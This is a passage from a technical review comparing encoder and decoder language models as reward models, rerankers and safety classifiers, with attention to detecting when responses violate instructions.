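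These results alone can't show whether attention or pretraining is responsible, because the twins differ in both. Models retrained from one type to the other give better evidence. Retraining a decoder as an encoder lets every token attend to every other, but at 400 million parameters its MNLI score fell from 88.2 to 87.6, and the score didn't rise by more than half a point at any of the six sizes. On retrieval, the same retraining closed about two thirds of the gap with the encoder twin at 400 million parameters and nearly all of it at 1 billion.

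The encoders retrained as decoders provide stronger evidence. They finished with causal attention, but scored higher on MNLI than the decoders retrained as encoders at all six sizes. If the direction of attention were the main reason for the encoders' lead, the decoders retrained as encoders should have scored higher. A model's long first stage of training seems to matter more than the direction of its attention at the end.

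However, the second stage was only about 2.5% as long as the first. Perhaps a decoder needs much more training to make good use of the tokens to the right of each position.

Encoders are worse than decoders at producing text. On ten tasks meant for generative models, the 1-billion-parameter decoder averaged 59.0 and the encoder 50.7. That rules out the encoders as judges that write out their verdicts, but it doesn't matter for a classifier (a later section covers Ettin models used as safety judges).

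### Does the pretraining objective explain the gap?

Another experiment varied only the pretraining and gave every model bidirectional attention during fine-tuning. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Some learned to predict the next token, some to predict masked words, and some learned one and then the other.

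Masked-word pretraining generally gave better results than next-token pretraining on classification, including MNLI, and on answering questions about a passage. The gap on classification grew with model size. Next-token pretraining did as well or better at labelling single words, such as names of people and places, where distant context matters less. Every model had bidirectional attention when it did these tasks, so reading in both directions at that stage was evidently not enough to make up for next-token pretraining.

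The two kinds of pretraining still differed in attention as well as objective. Next-token prediction requires causal attention, so the models pretrained that way used bidirectional attention only during fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps. The experiment shows that removing the causal restriction from a decoder doesn't make it equivalent to an encoder. It can't show whether the difference came from predicting masked words or from using bidirectional attention during pretraining.

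This agrees with Ettin, but the two studies disagree about whether it helps to train a model on next-token prediction before switching to masked words. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments, models that spent the first quarter of a fixed training budget on next-token prediction and the rest on masked words reliably outperformed models trained only on masked words. They also gave a finished decoder and a finished encoder the same additional masked-word training, and the former decoder performed better. They therefore recommend building encoders from existing decoders. In Ettin, decoders retrained as encoders never matched models trained as encoders from the start on MNLI.

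*Seq vs Seq* attributes this to the amount of data. Next-token prediction gives the model feedback on every token, while masked-word training gives feedback only on the masked ones (40% of tokens in most of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' runs). A model therefore learns faster from next-token prediction at first, and 100 billion tokens may be too few for masked-word training to catch up. The learning curves for classification fit this explanation, with next-token prediction ahead for the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps before masked-word training overtook it.

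Another possible reason is the share of training that each model spent on masked-word prediction. The longest masked-word stage that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added to a finished model was 22,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens, almost exactly what Ettin's decoders received. But their model had first trained on 100 billion tokens of next-token prediction, and Ettin's on 2 trillion, so the masked-word stage was a third of their model's training and about a fortieth of Ettin's. Telling the two explanations apart would require retraining a fully trained decoder for far longer.

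Next-token prediction seems to help even an encoder that has already been trained. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted ModernBERT, the encoder whose recipe Ettin reproduces, to biomedical text. They switched it to next-token prediction for a while, then finished with a short stage of masked-word training. With the same data and compute, this beat masked-word training alone by 0.3 to 0.8 points across 11 English tasks and by 1.2 to 2.8 across eight French ones. The benefit disappeared when they froze the lowest layers during the next-token stage, so it depended on changes to those layers.

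The detour model learned partly by causal prediction but reads in both directions when in use, so it is hard to treat "causal" as one property that is good or bad for understanding text.

### What happens when one direction is blocked?

Reranking researchers have tested attention more directly, by blocking some of the attention between the two texts in a cross-encoder. They wanted to save computation, but the results also show which parts of that attention the model needs.

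Schlatt, Fröbe and Hagen (2023), in *Investigating the Effects of Sparse Attention on Cross-Encoders*, stopped the query's tokens from attending to the document. The document's tokens could still attend to the query, and the starting marker, which is used to produce the score, could attend to everything. Between the two texts, information could therefore pass only from the query to the document, as in a causal model that reads the query first. Within the document, tokens could still attend to both earlier and later tokens.

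Blocking the route changed the results very little. Over four years of passage tasks from TREC Deep Learning, a public series of search tests with human relevance grades, nDCG averaged 0.615 with the route blocked and 0.619 with full attention. A statistical test found the two equivalent within a margin of 0.02. Schlatt and colleagues chose that margin because it is roughly the gap between the top two systems in those tests.

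They also limited each document token's attention to the four tokens on either side, plus the query and the marker, and the score was still 0.612. This second finding probably doesn't apply to detecting violations of instructions. A few words at a time are enough to show that a passage is about supplier delays, but not that a summary has a consistent tone or that its third paragraph contradicts its first.

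Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *MICE*, blocked the opposite direction: document tokens could not attend to the query, but query tokens could attend to the document. In this report's example, the response's words could not attend to the instruction, so the model would have to detect violations through the instruction's words attending to the response. They added restrictions cumulatively, starting with mostly minor ones on the separator tokens, and also retrained a model with Schlatt and colleagues' pattern. The scores are nDCG multiplied by 100, averaged over five runs. "Familiar" means the search data the models were trained for, and "new" means BEIR, a collection of search tasks from other fields.

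| What the model could not do | MiniLM, familiar | MiniLM, new | Ettin-32M, familiar | Ettin-32M, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 63.8 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 48.3 |
| Query attends to document | 63.0 | 44.9 | – | – |
| Marker attends to document | 64.0 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Marker attends to document, document attends to query | 63.0 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 46.7 |

On familiar data, blocking attention in either direction between query and document lowered MiniLM's score by less than a point. On new data, the third row shows that the last row's lead over the second (49.0 against 44.9) came with the restriction on the marker, so the lead isn't evidence that it is safer to stop the document from attending to the query than the reverse. Adding that block to the marker restriction lowered MiniLM's score by 1.2 points and Ettin-32M's by 2.0. Vast and colleagues conclude that the block does no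 harm, which is a little generous, since it left Ettin-32M 1.6 points below the unrestricted model on new data.

These results are surprising given earlier work on how cross-encoders work, which Vast and colleagues summarise. In an unrestricted cross-encoder, information about a match flows mainly from the document's tokens to the query's tokens, and from there to the marker. A causal model that reads the query first lacks this route. Models trained without it still rank documents almost as well, so they must have learned to carry the information some other way.

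Losing some of the evidence may hurt a model less when it judges relevance than when it detects violations, because many words can show that a document is relevant, while a violation may depend on one phrase.

### A causal reranker against a bidirectional one

The models in those experiments were small encoders. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) compared causal and bidirectional attention in a modern decoder with about 3 billion parameters, which they had pretrained themselves. Their budget didn't cover training a second model from scratch, so they took a checkpoint of the causal model at 245 billion tokens and used the remaining 42 billion to train it on masked words with bidirectional attention. They then fine-tuned both versions as rerankers in the same way, taking the score from the logits of "true" and "false" at the end of the prompt.

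| Version | TREC DL | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, query then passage | 0.641 | 0.544 |
| Bidirectional, query then passage | 0.643 | 0.544 |
| Causal, query, passage, query again | 0.647 | 0.551 |

The first two rows are practically the same. Repeated runs of the causal version varied by about 0.001 (one standard deviation), and Lin and colleagues treat differences of about that size as noise.

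The bidirectional model did learn to use later tokens. Blocking attention to them in the finished model lowered its average score on three of the test sets from 0.753 to 0.700. The causal model, which never sees later tokens, did as well as the unblocked bidirectional model. The cross-encoders showed the same pattern, in which a network uses an available route for information but can learn to manage without it.

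The comparison somewhat favours the causal model, because the bidirectional one was pretrained mostly as a decoder. Ettin's retrained decoders, which were also pretrained mostly as decoders, remained well behind true encoders on MNLI. Lin and colleagues leave training a bidirectional model from scratch to future work.

The third row is the most useful for anyone building a detector. Repeating the query after the passage gives a causal model a second set of query tokens that can attend to the passage. The final position can then use a representation of the query that already reflects the passage. Repeating the query raised the score by 0.006 on TREC DL and 0.007 on BEIR, several times the variation between runs, whereas training on 2.6 times as many examples raised the scores by 0.005 and 0.001.

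Lin and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the gain. Repeating the query in the bidirectional version would have been a good test, but they didn't try it. If repeating the query had helped there too, the benefit would have to come from something else, such as the extra computation that the added tokens allow.

To detect violations, a developer would repeat the instruction after the response, or put each constraint there as a question. In the generative judge's prompt from the first section, the requirement comes before the summary being judged, so the requirement's tokens can't draw on the summary. Restating "it does not mention prices" at the end would fix that and add only a few tokens, while repeating a long system prompt would add many more. None of these studies measured the effect on violations, but changing the prompt is much easier to try than a new architecture.

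### Borrowing from encoders and reading in reverse

Two projects have tried to give reward models some of the benefits of reading text backward while keeping the underlying decoder. Both report gains, though not for the reasons a reader would expect from the projects' names.

Zang's interaction distillation trains a reward model to imitate an encoder's attention. The teacher is DeBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI, an older NLI set. It reads the winning and losing responses together, each with its prompt, and produces a map $A$ of how strongly every token attends to every other. The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, reads the two separately as usual. Zang then takes the queries and keys from its last layer and computes the map it would have if attention were unrestricted:

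$$A^{\text{sim}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The training loss adds the distance between the two maps to the usual Bradley-Terry term. After training, the teacher is no longer needed and the reward model uses ordinary causal attention, so running it takes no extra compute.

The new reward model averaged 68.1% accuracy over six sets of preference tests, compared with 64.8% for a standard one. GPT-4o also compared the policies trained with each model. Excluding ties, it preferred the policies trained with the new model in 61% of comparisons on helpfulness and 66% on harmlessness.

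Zang's own controls suggest that this improvement comes from the teacher's training on NLI rather than from its bidirectional attention. With a DeBERTa teacher that had the same bidirectional attention but no NLI training, average accuracy on RMB, a reward model benchmark that supplied two of the six sets, was 56.5%, no better than the standard model's 56.7%. With the NLI-trained teacher, it was 58.1%. The teacher without NLI training still helped somewhat in policy training, where the average win rate was 58%, compared with 63% with the NLI-trained teacher. Replacing DeBERTa with the older BERT, with NLI training in both cases, made hardly any difference to the win rate.

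So the reward model seems to have gained mostly from a teacher model that could recognize how two texts agree or conflict. This is encouraging for violation detection, which needs the same ability, but developers might be able to teach it more simply by including NLI examples in the reward model's own training. Zang didn't compare the two methods.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a case in which causal attention does limit what the reward model can use. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. If it scores step 2 as soon as step 2 ends, steps 3 to 5 cannot affect that score.

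Their model reads each solution twice, once in the normal order and once with the steps reversed. The words inside each step stay in order and attention stays causal in both passes. A small added network then decides, for every step, how much weight $\sigma_t$ to give the forward score:

$$r_t = \sigma_t\, r_t^{\text{forward}} + (1-\sigma_t)\, r_t^{\text{reverse}}$$

The lowest step score becomes the score of the solution.

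One example uses the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15, in which each term is double the previous one plus 1. In step 2, the solution guesses the formula $2n-1$, which is wrong from the third term on, and later steps give a faulty proof of it. The forward pass scored step 2 at 1.00 because the guess looked reasonable. The reverse pass, which had already processed the faulty proof and the final answer, scored it at 0.29, and the combined score was 0.31.

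Two passes could help just because two opinions are better than one, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues also averaged two separately trained forward models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they measured how often the top-scoring solution out of 8 to 128 was correct. Averaged over the 12 settings in that comparison, the results were:

| Method | Correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | 46.9% |
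| One reverse pass | 46.3% |
| Two forward models, averaged | 47.7% |
| Forward and reverse, averaged equally | 49.8% |
| Forward and reverse, with learned weights | 50.9% |

Reverse order alone was slightly worse than normal order. Combining the two orders added about three points, and learned weights added a little more, while a second forward model added less than a point. The two passes make different mistakes. Each is more accurate where it has already processed most of the text, which is near the end of a solution for the forward pass and near the beginning for the reverse pass.

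This problem would arise for a detector that marks violations sentence by sentence as it reads, but not for one that gives a single verdict at the end, because the last token can attend to the whole response. Suppose the instruction asks for a story whose first line turns out to be a lie. A causal model can't score that line properly when it reaches it, but an encoder could, and so could a decoder that returned to the line after reading the rest. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested only mathematics, where errors in early steps often become apparent later. The second pass doubles the computation, but it added only about 5% to the time per solution because the two passes can run in parallel.

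## How do small encoders compare with large decoders?

Small encoders can match decoders many times their size on a task they were trained for, and they run far faster. They do worse when one model has to cover many kinds of text, which a detector of instruction violations must do. The studies below test preference prediction, safety classification and search reranking, and none of them compares the two designs on detecting instruction violations.

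### TinyRM, a reward model with 400 million parameters

Pan (*Tiny Reward Models*, 2025) built a family of reward models called TinyRM from ModernBERT, an encoder with 150 million or 400 million parameters. Pan first tried the standard design, which puts a classification head on either the starting marker's vector or the average of all the vectors. Both this and labelling every token by whether it came from the winning or the losing response worked poorly.

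The format that worked was a fill-in-the-blank text. It starts with a criterion such as "Which response is safer?", gives the two responses as choice 0 and choice 1, and ends with "The better option is choice" and a masked word for the model to fill in. ModernBERT was pretrained to fill in masked words, so this format uses what it has already learned, much as a yes/no score uses what a decoder has learned.

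Pan tested the models on RewardBench, the early leaderboard from Lambert and colleagues. A model has to prefer the better of two responses, so random guessing scores 50%. The specialists in the table are three models, one for each category.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM specialists | Encoder | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
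| TinyRM specialists | Encoder | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | Encoder | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Encoder | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | Decoder-based scorer | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | – | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The larger specialists came within five points of a decoder 175 times their size and scored slightly higher on reasoning (mathematics and code). But this result depends on sorting the inputs by category first. When Pan trained a single 400-million-parameter model on all the data, it averaged 75.6, lower than the 150-million-parameter specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model either. The lack of a good general model is a problem for detecting violations, because a single instruction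 can combine a word limit, a tone and a banned topic.

TinyRM also received both responses together, whereas in the official test a reward model scores each one separately. An encoder that reads two solutions side by side can look for the line where they differ. Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, but argues that developers could use the model in the same way.

TinyRM's choice between two responses, like any pairwise verdict, doesn't show whether either one broke a rule. It's also unclear whether the model receives the user's request. The paper lists a "problem statement" as part of the input, but its printed example contains only a general criterion and two answers.

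Chat is probably the closest of the three categories to ordinary instruction-following, and TinyRM's specialists did worst there. Pan suggests that decoders have an advantage because most of them have already been trained on conversations. In support of this, one round of such training raised the encoder's chat score from 78.8 to 83.9. Pan's other explanation is a shortage of good data. About 161,000 of the 183,000 chat pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset where Dou and colleagues found that the replies alone partly predict which one people preferred.

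The OpenAssistant model is an older encoder of the same size. It beat TinyRM's specialist on chat but did worse than guessing on reasoning, and its average was 21.5 points lower. Because two encoders of equal size can differ this much, an old encoder's low place on a leaderboard is weak evidence against encoders in general.

### Encoders as safety judges

A safety judge decides whether a response is harmful, which amounts to checking every response against the same constraint. Jeon, Medler and colleagues fine-tuned Ettin encoders for this in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (June 2026), using 563,216 pairs of prompts and responses from 16 language models. Seven judges labeled the pairs by majority vote. Two were LlamaGuard 3 and LlamaGuard 4, which Meta trained for safety, and the other five were general language models with different prompts. All seven are decoders, so the encoders learned from the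 kind of model they were meant to replace. The judges often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement among several judges, corrected for chance) of 0.23.

The test set had 42,899 responses to prompts from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, two benchmarks that were not in the training data. Missed harm is the share of harmful responses that a judge did not flag.

| Judge | F1 | Missed harm | Precision | Responses flagged |
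|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate prompt (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.767 | 20.8% | 0.743 | 5.1% |
| SorryBench prompt (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.706 | 11.2% | 0.585 | 7.3% |
| Ettin-150M | 0.547 | 42.2% | 0.519 | 4.8% |
| Ettin-400M | 0.449 | 14.6% | 0.304 | 13.4% |
| LlamaGuard-4 (12B) | 0.385 | 65.8% | 0.440 | 3.5% |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.319 | 0.6% | 0.190 | 25.1% |

Both encoders had a higher F1 than LlamaGuard-4 and missed fewer harmful responses, but the two best prompted judges had a much higher F1 than either encoder. In 1,000 responses, Ettin-400M, the larger encoder, would flag about 134, of which 41 would be harmful, and miss seven harmful ones. The AILuminate judge would flag 51, of which 38 would be harmful, and miss ten. Ettin-400M would therefore catch three more harmful responses than the judge but raise about seven times as many false alarms.

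Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M are about equally good at telling harmful responses from safe ones. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random harmful response scores higher than a random safe one, is 0.939 for Ettin-150M and 0.929 for Ettin-400M. Ettin-400M has a lower F1 but misses far fewer harmful responses, mainly because the two models differ in how high a score must be to count as harmful, which a later section discusses.

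The prompted judges differ more than the encoders do. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.706 with the SorryBench prompt, while the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.319 and 0.289 with two other prompts. A judge's definition of harm seems to matter a lot. The top judge follows the rules of AILuminate, which supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 test prompts, so its definition probably matches the labels especially well.

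There is also a puzzle about those labels. Jeon and colleagues describe them as prompt-level, meaning that they record whether the prompt was harmful and don't depend on the response. But the published scores imply how many of the 42,899 rows count as harmful:

$$\text{share harmful} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{share flagged}}{\text{recall}}$$

The implied share of examples labeled harmful is 0.743 × 5.1% / 0.792, or 4.8%, for the AILuminate judge, and between 4.3% and 4.8% for the other rows of the table. AILuminate consists of prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, so labels based only on the prompts should mark far more than 5% of examples as harmful. The labels therefore seem to depend on the responses. If the judges' own votes helped to produce the labels, the table overrates the judges relative to the encoders.

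#### Why the high-agreement subset flatters the judges

Jeon and colleagues also report results for the responses on which the judges mostly agreed. On this subset, Ettin-400M's F1 rises to 0.900, and the Claude judge's rises from 0.319 to 0.999. The judges improve largely because of how the subset is selected. It includes a response only if none of the seven judges flagged it or at least five did. This excludes any response that only the Claude judge wrongly flagged, and it leaves none of the seven judges with any false alarms. At least five judges flagged each harmful response in the subset, so their average recall must be at least five sevenths, or 71%. The encoders' outputs weren't used to select the subset, so the selection doesn't remove their mistakes in the same way.

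The paper concludes from the higher scores that noisy labels limit the encoders more than architecture does. That may be right, but filtering by agreement also removes the hardest cases, which would raise the scores even if every label were correct. Better evidence comes from encoders trained only on high-agreement labels, which scored about five points higher on the high-agreement subset than encoders trained on all the labels (0.900 to 0.851 at 400 million parameters, and 0.853 to 0.800 at 150 million). Moving from 150 million to 400 million parameters also added about five points, so cleaner labels helped about as much as the larger model. However, this test favours models whose training labels went through the same filter.

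#### Speed and cost

The encoders' clearest advantage is speed. In batches of eight on a server with eight V100 GPUs, Ettin-150M judged 245 responses a second, Ettin-400M judged 101, and LlamaGuard-4 judged 1.3. Their median times per response were 3.6, 9.4 and 718 milliseconds. At the server's price of $22.03 an hour, judging a million responses would cost about $25 with Ettin-150M, $60 with Ettin-400M and $4,700 with LlamaGuard-4.

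When the models took one response at a time, Ettin-150M's speed advantage over LlamaGuard-4 shrank from 187 times to 58 times. The V100 is an old processor, and better software for running LlamaGuard would probably narrow the gap further but is unlikely to close it. Jeon and colleagues didn't time the prompted judges, which had the best F1.

#### From one fixed rule to many

The encoders read only the last request and its response, so they could miss harm that depended on earlier turns. This looks more like a consequence of the chosen input than a limitation of encoders, since Ettin accepts up to 8,192 tokens and could read many conversations in full. Jeon and colleagues, however, call it a fundamental limitation of encoders. A detector of instruction violations would need to read the system prompt and earlier turns, because they often contain constraints.

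An encoder that detects violations of instructions would also have a harder task than one that judges safety. The rule against harmful responses is the same in every training example, so an encoder can learn it once and store it in its weights. A constraint such as "without mentioning prices" is part of the instruction and changes from one instruction to the next. The success of encoders as safety judges shows that they can apply a fixed rule with little compute, but it's weaker evidence that they can apply a new rule given in the input.

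### Rerankers from 17 million to 27 billion parameters

Reranking is closer in this respect, because every query sets a new requirement. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, October 2026) compared rerankers on ten collections. For each query, every reranker reordered the same 100 passages from a keyword search called BM25. The scores are nDCG multiplied by 100. The web searches are the five years of TREC Deep Learning, and the other collections cover subjects such as medicine, science and arguments.

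| Reranker | Type | Parameters | Web search | Other collections | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Encoder-large | Encoder | – | 63.6 | 54.4 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | Decoder | 0.6B | 56.8 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Prism-0.8B | Decoder | 0.8B | 59.4 | 54.8 | 57.1 |
| Prism-4B | Decoder | 4B | 62.0 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Decoder | 8B | 60.7 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Prism-9B | Decoder | 9B | 62.4 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
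| The study's own reranker | Decoder | 9B | 62.0 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| The study's own reranker | Decoder | 27B | 62.8 | 56.4 | 59.6 |

Across all ten collections, Set-Encoder scored 59.0, and the decoders with 8 or 9 billion parameters scored between 59.0 and 59.4. Dinzinger and colleagues don't give Set-Encoder's size, but encoders labelled "large" usually have 300 to 400 million parameters, so it is probably more than 20 times smaller than those decoders.

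Set-Encoder's average combines very different results, and the difference matters for detecting violations. It has the highest score in the table on web search, ahead of even the 27-billion-parameter decoder, but the lowest on the other collections, behind a decoder with 0.6 billion parameters. The web searches use passages from MS MARCO, which is standard training data for rerankers. The encoder apparently learned that kind of search very well but generalized less well to new subjects. TinyRM also performed worse as a single general model than as separate specialists, which is consistent with this.

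Unlike a plain cross-encoder, Set-Encoder also lets the candidate passages attend to each other, so it can compare them before scoring each one. Some of its strength on web search may come from these comparisons rather than from its bidirectional reading of the query and passage.

Size had less effect on the decoders than training did. Qwen3-0.6B scored 26.6 when Dinzinger and colleagues asked it whether each passage answered the query, while the reranker trained from it scored 56.1. A newer Qwen model 45 times as large, with 27 billion parameters, scored 56.4 without any reranking training.

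Large decoders had a clearer lead in an earlier comparison of 22 methods, *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025). It included monoBERT, a 340-million-parameter BERT reranker from 2019, and RankLLaMA, which is built on Llama 2. On the seven established test sets for which both have scores, monoBERT averaged 55.7 and the 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA averaged 60.5. Language models may have seen material from these older test sets during pretraining, so Abdallah and colleagues also collected 148 queries, with documents, from after April 2025. On these, monoBERT scored 57.0 and the 13-billion-parameter RankLLaMA scored 59.0. The smaller gap is consistent with the decoders having benefited from earlier exposure to the older test material, but 148 queries are too few to confirm this.

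On the same new queries, a small encoder called MiniLM reranked the passages in 27 seconds. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote out their order as text took 53 minutes and ranked them less well. Most of the extra time came from generating text, which a decoder with a scalar head doesn't need to do.

#### How much the training recipe matters

The encoders in these comparisons might also have done better with different training. Morand, Vast and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders*, trained nine encoders with 17 million to 184 million parameters in six ways, running each combination three times. They chose encoders because earlier studies had found them better than decoders of the same size, but they didn't test any decoders.

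The weakest method trained the model to label each passage as relevant or irrelevant on its own. The two best methods trained it to compare passages, either by picking the relevant one from a group of eight or by reproducing the gap between the scores that stronger models gave to two passages. On LoTTE, a set of searches from outside the training data, the 32-million-parameter Ettin scored 0.352 with the weakest method and 0.516 with the best. That is slightly above the 0.509 that the 150-million-parameter Ettin scored with the weakest method.

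The choice of irrelevant passages for training also matters. The method with groups of eight used hard passages, meaning irrelevant ones that a strong search system had ranked highly. When Morand and colleagues trained Ettin-150M on the same hard passages with a simple pairwise loss, it scored 0.56 on searches from outside the training data, compared with 0.53 when it learned to copy a large language model's rankings. Hard passages can make training worse if some of those labeled irrelevant are actually relevant. One of the best methods did much worse when its examples came from only the top 50 search results, where such errors are common.

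A hard example for violations would pair a response that breaks only one constraint with a copy that breaks none, such as the summary with the price and the same summary without it. A developer who trained an encoder on such pairs and a decoder on ordinary preferences would learn very little about architecture from comparing the two models, because their training data would also differ.

#### Where large models earn their cost

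Large generative models seem most useful for searches that need reasoning. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten prompted language models with 26 embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. On classification, the best embedding model scored 90.8 and the best language model 85.2, though only the embedding models had labelled examples to learn from. On tasks involving pairs of texts, including entailment, the two groups were about even. On retrieval, the best language model led 64.5 to 56.0.

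It had an advantage in quality, but one pass through all 37 tasks cost $154, compared with 11 cents for an embedding model with a similar overall score. Many of the embedding models are also decoders, so El Assadi and colleagues are mainly comparing two ways of using a model rather than two architectures. Their results suggest that a small classifier could handle a ban on mentioning prices, while an instruction with several conditions might justify a larger model.

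### Base model, data and input

The choice of starting model makes a large difference even among decoders with the same kind of output. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) turned 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters into reward models. They trained each model in two ways, once with the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs and once to predict ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Within each method, all the models had the same training data and loss, but each had its own learning rate. Replacing Llama 3 models, the usual choice at the time, with the best model of similar size improved RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently better than their Llama counterparts.

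Ahrabian and colleagues then compared reward models built from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built from the pretrained version scored 72.9, and the one built from a version that had first learned to follow instructions from examples scored 84.2. The architecture, size and pretraining were identical, so the 11-point difference came from the instruction training. On the harder chat questions, the score rose from 53.7, barely above guessing, to 70.8.

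TinyRM's base model, ModernBERT, had no instruction training before Pan's experiments, while the decoders on the leaderboard mostly started from chat models. An encoder that loses to such a decoder may do so because it lacks that training, not necessarily because of how it reads text.

Ahrabian and colleagues also checked which of 33 common benchmarks best predicted a model's quality as a reward model. The best predictor was ANLI, a collection of NLI problems that people wrote to fool language models. This supports using NLI results to estimate how well a model will judge responses, but the correlation may partly reflect general ability, since strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks.

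A further experiment separates the reward model's design from its input. In *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), a language model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a small reward model picks one. The reward model is a bidirectional encoder with about 2 million parameters. It reads the vectors that the language model computed at the end of each reasoning step instead of the solution's text.

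When Li and Zhu replaced the encoder's attention with a simpler network that processes each step separately and averages the results, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points across eight settings and sometimes improved. Changing the input from vectors to text had a larger effect. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate at which the reward model chose a correct solution fell from 86.3% to 82.2%. The probability that it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one for the same problem fell from 0.714 to 0.519, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

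The text version was at a serious disadvantage, however, because it started from random weights and had to learn to read from a few hundred problems, while the vectors came from a fully pretrained language model. A pretrained encoder such as Ettin would probably have got much more out of the text. In the main tests, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that reads text did better than HSRM on the hardest mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that a scorer depends much more on pretrained representations than on the small network on top of them.

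Li and Zhu tested this approach only on mathematics, but it might also work for instructions, since a model's vectors could contain information about whether it has kept to a word limit or avoided a banned topic. The approach also requires access to the internals of the model that wrote the response, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide.

### The missing experiment

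None of these studies trains an encoder and a decoder of the same size on the same labelled violations and compares how many each one catches. IF-RewardBench doesn't provide this comparison either, because it includes no encoders.

Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to set up, because the Ettin suite already provides matched pairs of encoders and decoders. A researcher could train both models in each pair, with the same loss, to classify whether a response followed or violated a constraint. Code could label the examples with mechanical constraints, but people would have to label the rest. The decoder's input should repeat the constraint after the response, so that causal attention doesn't put the decoder at an avoidable disadvantage.

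The test should include types of constraint that were absent from the training data, because Set-Encoder's results suggest a small encoder might struggle with them. Adding the Ettin models that switched from one design to the other would help separate the effects of attention from those of pretraining. Training larger decoders in the same way would show how much larger a decoder must be to match or beat the encoder. The small models would need relatively little compute, since each of Morand and colleagues' runs took less than 20 hours on a single H100 graphics processor.

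## Is it better to output a score or to write out a judgement?

Written reasoning helps a judge most when it has to count, calculate or check something step by step. It adds little on questions of taste, and in one test on short stories it made verdicts worse. In the published test closest to detecting violations, a model that answered immediately scored 91.6%, compared with 83.8% for one that reasoned first, but the two also had different base models.

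For the 47-word summary that gives a price, a scorer outputs one number, while a generative judge can write that the text has 47 words, a formal tone and a price in its last sentence. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual trade-off: scalar models need little compute and are often accurate on data like their training data, but they don't show why one response wins. Researchers have to keep the base model fixed to isolate the effect of the verdict's form.

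### Two rewards from the same language model

Razin and colleagues came closest to this, in the comparison of scalar heads with implicit rewards from the first section. They call a model with a scalar head an explicit reward model. Its reward is a weighted sum of the vector $h_{x,y}$ that the language model computes for the instruction and response. An implicit reward model has no head. With $\pi$ for the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model (usually the same model before training) and $\beta$ for a positive constant, its reward is

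$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train language models on preferences, also produces an implicit reward model. Earlier studies found that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones, which is odd given how similar the two are.

Razin and colleagues ruled out one suggested reason, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They proved that for the model to score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, its probability of writing a correct response need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that probability was negligible before training, it can stay negligible. They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return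 to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit model in 98.0%, but the implicit model never wrote a valid route.

Their own explanation comes from following a single training step. Suppose training changes only the last layer and leaves the vectors $h$ alone. A step on a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$ then changes the explicit reward of some other response $y'$, to the same instruction or a different one $x'$, by

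$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x', y') \approx \eta\, g\; h_{x',y'} \cdot \left(h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model separates the pair better. The wording of $y'$ matters only through its vector. These vectors tend to reflect meaning, so if the winner is a summary without prices, a price-free summary in other words should gain as well.

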